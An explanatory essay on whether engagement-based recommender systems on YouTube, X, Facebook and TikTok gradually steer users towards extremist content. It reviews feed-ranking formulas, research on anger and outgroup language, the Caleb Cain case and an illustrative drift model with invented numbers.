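# How step-by-step recommendations can lead a person towards extremism without any system understanding it

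## What is a recommender system, and what is it accused of?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on an online service, such as the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in a Facebook or X feed, or the next clip on TikTok. Services use this software because they host so much material. By 2019, people were uploading more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and the site's recommendations accounted for more than 70 percent of the time users spent there, according to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). A service could instead list the newest items first, but this rewards accounts that post like spammers, as Moehring, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Better Feeds* (2025).

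Since 2018, journalists, researchers and at least one former YouTube engineer have accused recommender systems of leading some users towards extremist politics, one recommendation at a time. The best-known accusers think this results from the way the software picks items, and do not claim that anyone intended it.

### How an item reaches the screen

A large platform may hold billions of items and has to choose a few dozen while the user waits. Moehring and colleagues, a working group of academics and industry veterans, describe the stages of this process. The first is moderation, in which the platform removes items that break its rules. The second is candidate generation, in which a rough method that needs little computing power selects some of the remaining items that this user might like.

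X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so its feed makes a convenient example. According to the description that X (2026) released with the code in May, candidate posts come mainly from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search through everybody else's posts. For that search, one neural network turns the user's characteristics and past behaviour into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same kind. The software then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

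Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to make each of several responses to each candidate post. X's description lists fifteen responses, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. By August 2026 the number had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk-through of the code X released that month. A formula then combines the estimates into one score per post, and the software sorts the posts by score.

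The last step, re-ranking, changes the order for other purposes, mainly variety. On X, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third keeps 43.75 percent, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. The system starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows about 35.

Then the user responds, if only by scrolling past, and the service logs the response. One recommendation and the user's response to it make up a *step*. The next time the user loads the feed, the system takes the logged response into account, so a single evening's viewing can change what it recommends. Over a longer period, engineers also retrain the prediction model on the accumulated records. Those records contain responses only to items that people saw, so each version of the model depends partly on which items the previous version helped select.

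### One number for each item

Written out, the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ w_k × P(action k | user, item)

P(action k | user, item) is the estimated probability that a user who sees the item will take action k, such as liking it or watching to the end. The weight w_k sets how much that action counts. The sign Σ means the sum, over all the actions, of each probability multiplied by its weight. X publishes the same formula, with positive weights for likes, replies and reposts and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports.

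A model estimates the probabilities from logged behaviour, while people at the company choose the weights. Platforms adjust the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out in discussing the formula Twitter published in 2023. In some systems a neural network outputs the score directly, but people still decide beforehand how much each kind of behaviour is worth and attach those values to the network's training data.

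Most of the actions in such formulas are forms of *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as watching, liking, commenting and sharing, which the platform uses as its signal of success. *Engagement ranking* orders items by how much engagement each is likely to get from this user. Moehring and colleagues count it among the most common designs in the industry, and a service that sells advertising has an obvious motive to use it. Many platforms also add terms for how a user would probably answer a survey question about the item, or for the reliability of its source.

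A small example shows what the weights can do. Suppose that a user who follows local politics opens a video app, and that two candidates are left. One is a patient explanation of a plan for new housing. The other is a clip mocking the people who oppose the plan. With invented weights and probabilities, the sums might come out like this:

| Action | Weight | Explainer: probability | Explainer: product | Mocking clip: probability | Mocking clip: product |
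|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Comment | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Watch to the end | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Tap "not interested" | −10 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| **Score** | | | **1.18** | | **1.60** |

The mocking clip ranks first because of comments, even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like the explainer, half as likely to dismiss it, and at least as likely to finish it. Without comments, the explainer would lead by 0.22 (1.10 to 0.88). The clip's probability of drawing a comment is 0.08 higher, so it ranks first whenever comments have a weight above 0.22 / 0.08 = 2.75. The formula has no term for mockery, housing or politics, and a likely comment adds the same amount to the score whether it would be "well said" or an insult.

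This is a known weakness of comments as a signal. People comment both on things they like and on things they cannot stand, as Moehring and colleagues note, so knowing that someone commented on a post does not show whether they liked it. The eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, says that a user's negative reaction may therefore still count as a reason to recommend more of the same.

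X's real weights follow the same pattern as the invented ones. In the August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. Each weight is multiplied by the estimated chance that this particular viewer will take that action, not by a count of how many people have taken it. So the weight of −234 for a report doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some people concluded after dividing it by 0.5. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score, so part of the tenfold gap between a reply and a like only makes up for replies being rarer.

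In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users' seeing "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger in order to get a response. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduced his post. Bier was responding to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which found that the feed amplified posts at odds with users' own stated values. X responded to the problem by adding another weight, which Bier described as a fifteenfold boost to the reply predictor for friends' posts. The published code adds 15 to the base weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other, so replies to such posts count four times as much as before.

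The episode is about as close to the housing example as a real platform will probably come. Nobody at X needed to write a rule favouring anger, and the company has been removing hand-written rules from its ranking. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, Twitter's engineers used to define hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained an image. The present ranking model instead works from sequences of past engagement, and no engineer specifies what makes a post relevant. Separate software looks for spam and breaches of policy.

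### Extreme opinions, extreme acts and rabbit holes

People use the word *radicalisation* in different ways in this dispute. Broadly, it means a change in belief, feeling or conduct towards stronger support for one side of a political conflict. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, security officials used it for whatever comes before terrorism, and several early models represented that as a single climb. In a 2005 model, the climb was a staircase on which nobody could skip a floor, starting with perceived injustice on the ground floor and ending with the dehumanising of enemy civilians as targets.

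*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) replaced the staircase with two separate pyramids. The base of the opinion pyramid is people who do not care about a cause. The next level is people who believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it, followed by people who do justify violence. The top level is people who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels when moving up or down either pyramid.

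Radical belief and violence are kept apart because most people with radical ideas never act on them. McCauley and Moskalenko put the share who never do at 99 percent, a rough figure based on comparing perhaps hundreds of jihadist actors in the United States or Britain with tens of thousands of people there who hold radical opinions. Even if the share who act were several times higher, it would still be a small minority. Some people also join in violence without holding the ideas at all, out of love for a friend or for status or revenge. Scholars still disagree about whether belief or violence should be the test of radicalisation. *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* quotes one researcher's description of this split as the field's "principal conceptual fault line".

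The distinction between holding extreme opinions and being ready to commit violence considerably narrows the question about recommender systems. Viewing logs record what people watched, and surveys can pick up their opinions, but neither comes close to measuring who is ready to hurt someone. If a person learns to despise immigrants over a year of watching videos, that change of opinion matters in itself, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they will attack someone.

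A second confusion is between rabbit holes and radicalisation pathways. A *rabbit hole* is a run of recommendations on an ever narrower theme. A *radicalisation pathway* is a sequence of steps that ends in extremist content, or in views far from those the user started with. The two may coincide, but someone who starts with videos about jogging and ends up watching little except ultramarathons has gone down a rabbit hole without encountering extremism. A pathway could also cover many themes, such as self-help, comedy and video games, with politics only a side topic.

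### Where the accusation came from

The ultramarathon example comes from *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (Tufekci, 2018), the New York Times opinion article that made the accusation famous. In 2016 Zeynep Tufekci, then an associate professor at the University of North Carolina, was watching Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube to check some quotations. The site began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and soon got left-leaning conspiracy theories about secret government agencies and the 11 September attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism.

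Tufekci blamed YouTube's business model, not a plot by its engineers. Google, which owns YouTube, earns more the longer people watch, and its software had apparently detected that people are drawn to content more extreme than what they started with. She also suggested that viewers' tastes change, comparing YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food until its customers adjust and ask for more. Her article treated increasingly extreme content and extremism as the same thing, describing a "rabbit hole of extremism" even though some of its examples involved no extremism.

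Tufekci's evidence was thin, and she acknowledged this, saying that good data was hard to get because Google was reluctant to share it. She didn't report how many videos she watched or how many recommendations followed. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific the day after it appeared, but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who had worked on the recommendations, helped with that investigation.

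The article did not follow a particular person. Kevin Roose did in June 2019, when The New York Times published his profile of Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old from West Virginia who had spent nearly five years watching far-right videos before turning against them. Cain downloaded his YouTube history and gave it to Roose. It showed over 12,000 videos watched and more than 2,500 searches. Cain said he began to change in late 2014, when YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk-show host who mixed advice on dating and job interviews with attacks on feminism. At the time, Cain was a liberal who had dropped out of college and was broke and depressed. Over the next two years he went on to watch a conservative comedian, a conspiracy theorist and a far-right activist. In 2016 he watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than double the previous year's number, and most came from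 far-right channels. After that year's election he reached channels that were openly white nationalist, though he said that even then he never accepted Holocaust denial or the call for a white state. In McCauley and Moskalenko's scheme, his case involves radical opinion but no violence.

Roose linked the story to a change in how YouTube ranked videos. Until 2012, YouTube designed its software to maximize views, and creators had learned to get clicks with exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails. In March of that year, the company gave more weight to watch time. Roose wrote that the new version had no built-in preference for political extremes and treated a white nationalist's monologue the same way as a cake-icing tutorial. But many far-right creators already made long, inflammatory videos, so the emphasis on watch time helped them.

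The log is far better evidence than Tufekci's recollections, but it still leaves the main question open. It goes back only to 2015, so Cain's memory is the only evidence for the first recommendation. It records what he watched, but nobody can say what he would have watched under a different ranking. He was lonely and looking for direction, and he made those 2,500 searches himself. Molyneux moved further right during the same years, so a loyal viewer would have moved with him even if the software had recommended nothing new. Cain later moved away from the right through the same site. In 2018 his recommendations began to include videos by left-wing creators, which he dismissed at first but came to agree with. YouTube's officials denied that the system steered people to extremes. They told Roose that, in internal tests, users who watched one extreme video got more moderate recommendations on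 average, but they declined to share the data.

### Four claims

The accusation that grew out of Tufekci's article and Cain's history combines several claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

It begins with the claim that engagement favours intensity. *Intensity* here means how strongly an item expresses anger, threat or contempt for an *outgroup*, a group that the audience sees as opposing or alien. Even a sarcastic joke has some intensity. If more intense items draw more engagement, the formula will tend to rank them higher. In the housing example, the mocking clip was assumed to have nine times the explainer's chance of a comment, but whether real audiences behave that way has to be measured.

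The second claim, that small steps accumulate, does not follow from the first. A slight tilt at each step might carry a user a long way or level off as the user gets bored, and YouTube's officials were in effect saying that it reversed. The accusation depends on *drift*, a gradual change over many steps in what the user sees or prefers, and Tufekci's restaurant analogy includes both kinds of change.

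Critics also claim that no single step looks harmful. Each item differs only a little from the one before and breaks no rule, so a moderator who reviews items one at a time finds nothing to remove. Cain's route from self-help to white nationalism fits this description fairly well. Tufekci's first example hardly fits it, because going from a campaign rally to Holocaust denial is a jump that anyone watching would have noticed.

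The last claim is that nobody sees the whole route. The user remembers a few videos, the software scores the next item, and the company tracks its totals. Whether this is true depends on what platforms choose to measure, which outsiders rarely know. The records do exist, since Cain could download his. If YouTube ran the tests its officials described, someone there had at least looked at where viewers of extreme videos went next, on average, but that is not the same as following one person through 12,000 videos.

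## Why does choosing for engagement favour anger, threat and contempt?

Engagement ranking can favour intense content only if people respond to it more than to other content. Researchers have mostly tested this by counting certain kinds of words in posts and comparing the counts with how often the posts were shared. A few have compared what a ranked feed shows people with what they would have seen in an unranked one, which is a better test of the ranking itself.

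### Moral and emotional words

Much of the debate goes back to *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* by Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), who collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. In each tweet, they counted the words, such as "hate", that were on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each of these moral-emotional words was associated with an average of 20 percent more retweets (19 percent for gun control, 17 percent for same-sex marriage and 24 percent for climate change). The effect multiplies, so a tweet with three such words should get 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times the retweets of a similar tweet with none.

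These results varied by topic and emotion, though people often cite them as a finding about anger. On same-sex marriage, where the mood on Twitter was mostly celebratory, positive moral-emotional words nearly doubled retweets and negative ones reduced them by 13 percent. On climate change, only the negative words increased retweets. Anger was associated with more sharing on climate change and less on same-sex marriage. Disgust had no significant effect, and sadness was associated with less sharing on all three topics.

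The main result did not hold up everywhere either. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them, on Covid-19 and on the Mueller investigation in the United States. Those were also the only two sets with enough data to control for factors such as the author's number of followers. With these controls, the effect remained in the Mueller tweets but shrank from 15 percent to an insignificant 1 percent in the Covid-19 tweets.

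Burton and colleagues then tried a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. A higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six datasets, and in five it was a better predictor than the count of moral-emotional words. They argued that large, noisy datasets easily produce correlations, and that the evidence for moral-emotional words looked no better than the evidence for X, Y and Z.

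Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a larger replication, registered in advance, and a pooled analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories. The replication found 15 percent more sharing per word, and the pooled analysis found 12 percent. The correlation therefore seems real but much smaller than first estimated. Pooling does less to answer the objection about causes, because combined correlational studies still show only a correlation.

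In the experiments reported in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (2025), Brady and Van Bavel found that moral-emotional wording itself made people more willing to share a message, though this measured intention rather than actual sharing. The experiments also suggest a motive. Partisans who shared such messages looked more committed to their own side, but people on the other side saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to.

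Word lists are also a crude way to detect moral content. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether each tweet in nine of the disputed datasets had moral content. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of the nine, often by a wide margin. For climate change the multiplier was 2.79, compared with 1.04 using a word list. This is work in progress, and it measures moral content in general rather than moral-emotional words. The model also agreed with human judges only slightly more often than the word lists did (72 percent of the time against 68 to 70), so better measurement alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

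### Naming the other side

Mentions of political opponents predict sharing far better than emotional words do. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the names of politicians and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing", and sorted them by whether they referred to the author's own side or the opposing one. Averaged over all their datasets, one more word of each kind went with these changes in sharing:

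| One more word | Change in shares or retweets |
|---|---|
| Referring to the opposing side | +67% |
| Referring to the author's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Expressing negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Expressing positive emotion | −5% |

The effect of naming opponents was larger for members of Congress (99 percent) than for news outlets (41 percent). Each word that named opponents also went with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, and strongly predicted comments and laughing reactions. Mockery seems to work as well as outrage, which fits the invented housing example, where a clip making fun of opponents got the most comments.

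Rathje and colleagues counted mentions of political opponents, whether or not the posts expressed the "animosity" in the paper's title. One of the most widely shared posts in their data, from a liberal outlet, announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. It counts as outgroup language although it contains no insult. The angry reactions suggest that hostility was common in posts about opponents, but they don't show that hostility made people share them. The data also come from one country in the tense years before its 2020 election.

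Rathje and colleagues offer an explanation from social identity theory, which holds that people want their own group to compare well with others. Because sharing is public, attacking opponents is an efficient way to show loyalty in a country where dislike of the other party has grown faster than warmth towards one's own.

### What the ranking adds

Share counts reflect both the audience's taste and the platform's choices. A post that ranks high reaches more people and so collects more shares. People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking, including a chronological one.

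Milli, Carroll and colleagues designed an audit to separate these things (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

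The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation here measures how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets were spread.) Among political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75. Ranked tweets also expressed more sadness (0.22), anxiety (0.23) and hostility to the opposing side (0.24). After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side. The ranked feed also left participants a little happier and considerably angrier. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave them happier and less angry, because platforms test their designs for whether users come back.

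The audit also asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They slightly preferred the ranked selection for tweets in general, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological one by 0.18 standard deviations, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Moehring and colleagues illustrate the mistake of taking engagement for preference with a comparison from another study, in which a party host sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping to eat less.

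Ranking tweets by users' stated wishes left attacks on the opposing side about as common as before, however. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted, and kept the top ten. Anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility all fell, but nearly all the hostility that disappeared was aimed at the user's own side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without tilting the feed further towards the user's own side. It is hard to know what people would have chosen from everything on Twitter, because they had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement.

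One reason people engage with posts they don't want to see may be that they argue with them. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats on X often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that the system responds to the replies by showing them more such posts. They have not tested this causally, but it would explain how a feed can fill with posts that the user objects to.

The audit by Milli and colleagues covered one platform at one time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It is still the most direct evidence that engagement ranking itself favours anger and hostility, beyond what people get from the accounts they follow. Moehring and colleagues cite it alongside a later experiment that reordered people's feeds on X.

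### Facebook's curve

Facebook had noticed something similar in its own data. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a note on how the company dealt with harmful posts. He wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to the line between what Facebook allows and what it bans, even when they say afterwards they did not like it. Content just inside the line is known as *borderline content*. He said the pattern held for almost every category of content and "no matter where we draw the lines".

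If that is right, stricter rules will not solve the problem. If Facebook banned the most provocative tenth of its posts, the posts just below the new line would draw the most engagement of those left. Facebook therefore decided to change the reward for provocative posts as well. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, the company planned to show a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line.

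Zuckerberg called the rising curve a natural pattern. Moehring and colleagues argue that it isn't natural at all, because ranking shapes what people engage with and what creators make. Facebook's data can hardly settle the disagreement, because they came from people already using a ranked feed. But the experiments on moral-emotional wording suggest that at least part of the response would exist without ranking.

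### Five likes for an angry face

Facebook's weighting of the angry emoji is the best-documented case of a formula that gave posts more reach for provoking anger. In 2016 the company added five reactions alongside "like": "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, the formula counted each of these as five likes. The theory was that posts with many reactions kept users on the site. One employee warned early on that this could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

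In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its score around what it called "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to bring people closer together. *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, a blog post on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, explains that likes still counted, but comments, shares and the other reactions counted for more. Rathje and colleagues point out that posts about political opponents attract comments and angry reactions, both of which the new score favoured. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report which found that the change had pushed up articles about abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages.

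The extra weight applied to "love" as well as "angry", and people used "love" far more, as the libertarian magazine Reason pointed out in a fair correction to some of the headlines. But on the political and news pages that Rathje and colleagues studied, "angry" was usually the most popular reaction, so the equal weights there mostly helped posts that made people angry.

Facebook's researchers found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain toxic comment on politics, low-quality news and misinformation, including about health and vaccines. At one time, an angry reaction counted as much as five likes. The company considered reducing the weight of reactions in 2019 but dropped the idea at the last moment, then cut it to one and a half likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. It later set the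 weight of "angry" to zero. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, Facebook reduced the weight of anger because this limited the spread of the bad content and because surveys showed that users disliked seeing the angry face on their own posts.

The last cut to the weight of angry reactions did not reduce engagement on Facebook, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog's summary of the Washington Post report. But when Facebook tested demoting posts that users had rated "bad for the world", engagement fell and the company did not adopt the change, according to New York Times reporting that Rathje and colleagues cite. The results may differ because angry reactions are a small part of the engagement that such posts draw. Ignoring those reactions would then have little effect on total engagement, while demoting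 the posts would also reduce comments and shares.

### What creators learn

Choosing for engagement also changes which posts get made, because creators can see which of their posts do well and make more of that kind. After the 2018 change, some political parties "shifted to the negative", according to an internal Facebook report quoted in Slashdot's extract from The Wall Street Journal's investigation. Many parties, including some that had shifted, told Facebook they were worried about the long-term effects on democracy. Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he feared that people would use Facebook less.

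This response also makes the effect of ranking harder to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of all posts are hostile and that ranking doubles their share of the feed to 20 percent. Creators notice, and hostile posts grow to 15 percent of everything published. The same doubling now gives them 30 percent of the feed. An audit that compares the ranked feed with a chronological one will find only the doubling from 15 to 30 percent, although hostile posts now take up three times the share they would have had without ranking. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the people who wrote their chronological tweets might already have learned what the ranking rewards, so the long-term effect could be larger than the one they measured.

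Political campaigns on TikTok face similar incentives. A study of the platform during Germany's federal election of February 2025 found that divisive political messages did well and that videos expressing negative emotions got more engagement. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), which misdates the election to 2024, cites the study as evidence that the recommender rewards divisiveness. Higher engagement by itself could also mean that viewers liked these videos more. Either way, a campaign manager looking at the figures would conclude that divisive and negative videos work.

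### Where calm or popular content wins

Positive content can also attract engagement. Rathje and colleagues note that the New York Times' list of most-emailed articles leans towards positive pieces, as do science articles that go viral. *Immigrant-critical alternative media in online conversations* summarises earlier research which found that content spreads when it stirs people up, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. Awe and anger both do this, while sadness tends to make people passive. That would explain why sad tweets did badly on all three of Brady and colleagues' topics.

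Pecher and colleagues compared topics on TikTok using 68 automated accounts that imitated users with particular interests. They ran the accounts for 10 or 16 days in September 2025 and January 2026. TikTok adapted its recommendations much more strongly to an interest in cooking than to an interest in vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. For vaccines and climate change, it also favoured neutral videos over polarising ones. However, it strongly reinforced an interest in American politics. An engagement ranking would not favour a quarrel about vaccines over a recipe if more people would finish watching the recipe, and a platform may also hold back sensitive topics on purpose.

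### Anger, threat and dehumanisation

The evidence that recommender systems favour anger, threat and dehumanisation is very uneven, though critics often group the three together. It is strongest for anger. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured anger more than any other emotion they measured, especially in political tweets. But anger did not help tweets about same-sex marriage.

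The evidence for threat is thinner. In the Twitter audit, the ranking favoured anxious tweets about half as strongly as angry ones, though a tweet can be anxious about anything. Brady and colleagues found that negative messages about climate change, such as warnings of environmental harm, spread further. *Immigrant-critical alternative media in online conversations* cites research that found that Facebook posts about immigration and security by right-wing politicians and groups drew many angry reactions and shares. None of these findings isolates the message that matters most here, that a particular group of people is a danger to the reader.

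There is some evidence that choosing for engagement favours contempt, since the Twitter ranking favoured hostility towards political opponents, but nobody in this research measured language that denies people's humanity. Such language is also difficult to study on large platforms, because moderators remove the plainest examples before any ranking. Zuckerberg's curve suggests that the remaining borderline content would do well, but that is only an inference from a general pattern. Disgust, perhaps the closest emotion in Brady and colleagues' data, gave no advantage.

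None of these studies has shown that people encounter anger, threat and contempt in that order. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2025), a year-long study of YouTube viewers, comes closest to testing this. As the year went on, the videos watched by people who became more extreme contained less angry language and more language about outgroups. But language about outgroups also increased in the videos watched by people whose opinions stayed much the same.

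## How can small steps add up to a large change?

A ranking that slightly favours hostile posts could take someone from self-help videos to white nationalism only if their tastes shifted a little with what they watched and the system then chose the next item to suit the shifted tastes. A small model illustrates when this loop carries someone a long way and when it soon stops. Its numbers are invented, and it does not describe any real platform.

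### A model of one user

Suppose every item falls on a scale of intensity from 0, a neutral report, to 10, open hatred of an outgroup. The user's position on this scale, u, is the intensity they are used to. A user at 2 is comfortable with mild sarcasm about the other side.

The user engages most with items a little more intense than this, at u + δ, where δ (delta) is a small fixed amount. The recommender is *myopic*, meaning that it picks whichever item will get the best response now and ignores any later effect on the user. It therefore always shows the item at u + δ. Watching the item moves the user part of the way towards it, by a fraction α (alpha) of the gap:

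new u = u + α × δ

If δ is 0.2 and α is 0.01, each step moves the user by 0.002. Moving one point takes 500 items, so the user is unlikely to notice. But at 50 items a day, the user moves 0.1 a day and gets from 2 to 8 in 60 days, after 3,000 items. Each item was only 0.2 above what the user was used to at the time. The last one, at about 8.2, would have been a poor choice on the first day, because the user would have engaged more with something at 2.2.

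For comparison, Caleb Cain averaged about eleven YouTube videos a day in 2016. At that rate, 3,000 items would take nine months, although an hour-long monologue presumably influences a viewer more than a short clip.

The loop moves the user only if both δ and α are nonzero. If α is zero, the user stays at 2 and keeps seeing items at 2.2. If δ is zero, the system shows items at exactly 2, where the user already is, so the user doesn't move. Halving either number doubles the time the change takes, to 120 days.

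The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues gives some reason to think δ is above zero for political content, because the engagement ranking picked angrier tweets than a chronological feed did. Other people's behaviour could also raise δ above zero. In the model and experiment of *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), people with extreme views engaged more actively, which pushed extreme items up the ranking for everyone who leaned the same way. Clicks on extreme content rose by about 20 percent.

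### What holds people back

So far, nothing in the model stops the user before the top of the scale. In reality, people have friends, jobs, other sources of news and opinions they formed long ago, and these probably pull them back. The model can represent this with a personal baseline, b. After each item, the user slides back by a fraction β (beta) of their distance from the baseline:

new u = u + α × δ − β × (u − b)

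The upward push is the same at every step (0.002), while the pull back grows as the user moves away from the baseline. The user stops where the two are equal, which is at b + αδ/β. For a user whose baseline is 2, different values of β give these results:

| Pull back per item (β) | Resting point | Position after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 0.0002 | 12, which is off the scale | 6.5 |
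| 0 | none | 8.0 |

With β at 0.001, the user gets stuck at 4 however long they keep watching. With β at 0.0002, the user slows down but passes 8 after about 4,600 items, or roughly three months. The software and the user's response to each item are the same in both cases, and the only difference is how strongly the rest of the user's life pulls them back.

The same system can therefore barely move most people and move a few a long way. Imagine 1,000 users who all start at 2. For 950 of them β is 0.01, for 40 it is 0.001, and for ten it is 0.0002. After a year, the 950 are at 2.2, the 40 are at 4 and the ten are close to 10, but the average has risen only from 2 to 2.35. YouTube's officials could therefore have been right that viewers of extreme videos got more moderate recommendations on average, and Cain's account could still be accurate.

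How much someone watches may matter more than the first version of the model suggests, because the pull of friends and work probably depends on how many days pass, not how many items the person watches. Suppose friends and work undo 5 percent of the distance each day. For someone who watches 50 items a day, that equals a β of 0.001, so the person stops at 4. Another person with the same daily pull watches 250 short clips a day, which takes about two hours at half a minute each. That person's β is only 0.0002, and they pass 8 in under three weeks.

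The baseline might also move. A person who spends months at 4 may make new friends there and come to regard 4 as normal. If the baseline closes one ten-thousandth of the gap between itself and the user at each step, the user with a β of 0.001 no longer stops at 4. They slow down sharply at first but keep climbing, and pass 8 after about sixteen months. Researchers who followed this person for two months could easily conclude that the drift had ended.

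### Do people get used to hostility?

The model assumes that people adapt to what they watch. The best-known evidence concerns *desensitisation*, the weakening of a reaction through repeated exposure. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reported two surveys and an experiment from Poland. In the experiment, 39 students read hate speech in the comments of an online forum and 36 read harmless comments, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Hate speech breeds hate, says new research* (2017). Both groups then answered questions about their acceptance of minorities and rated how offensive the hateful comments were. The students who had already read hate speech found it less offensive and expressed more prejudice.

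The surveys covered 1,007 adults and 682 teenagers. People who often came across hate speech found it less offensive, and those who found it less offensive were more prejudiced. But among adults who were equally sensitive to hate speech, those who came across it more often were less prejudiced. Soral and colleagues could not explain this. Surveys like these also can't rule out that prejudiced people spend more time where hate speech is common.

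The experiment is better evidence of cause, but it measured the students straight after they read the comments, so it can detect the model's α but not its β. If the students had recovered by the next morning, the pull back would be strong and nobody would drift far. The resting point depends on the ratio between the two effects, so evidence that people adapt cannot by itself show that they will end up somewhere extreme.

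*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021. In the pooled experiments, exposure to hate worsened attitudes towards the targeted groups by 0.41 standard deviations. The uncertainty range is 0.005 to 0.82, so the true average could be anything from negligible to large. Two further studies found that online hate led to more hate in comments. But exposure did not increase support for hateful content or political violence, and there were too few studies of political beliefs to pool their results. Most of what researchers know about adaptation therefore concerns prejudice rather than extremism.

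People may also get used to rudeness without getting used to anything worse. Meerson, Koban and Matthes surveyed Austrians twice in 2023, in a study that Alina Vianne Barr summarises for the University of Vienna. The more often people saw vulgar or harsh language, the less they supported moderating it. But they still wanted platforms to act on discriminatory statements and threats, however often they saw them. People who saw hateful content more often were also more likely to argue back.

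If this is right, α should shrink as content gets more intense. Suppose α falls to a tenth of its value once intensity passes 5. Each item then pushes the user up by only 0.0002, while even the weakest pull in the table moves a user at 5 back down by 0.0006. The user who would have passed 8 now stops at about 5. This person would come to see rude political content as normal, but not calls for violence.

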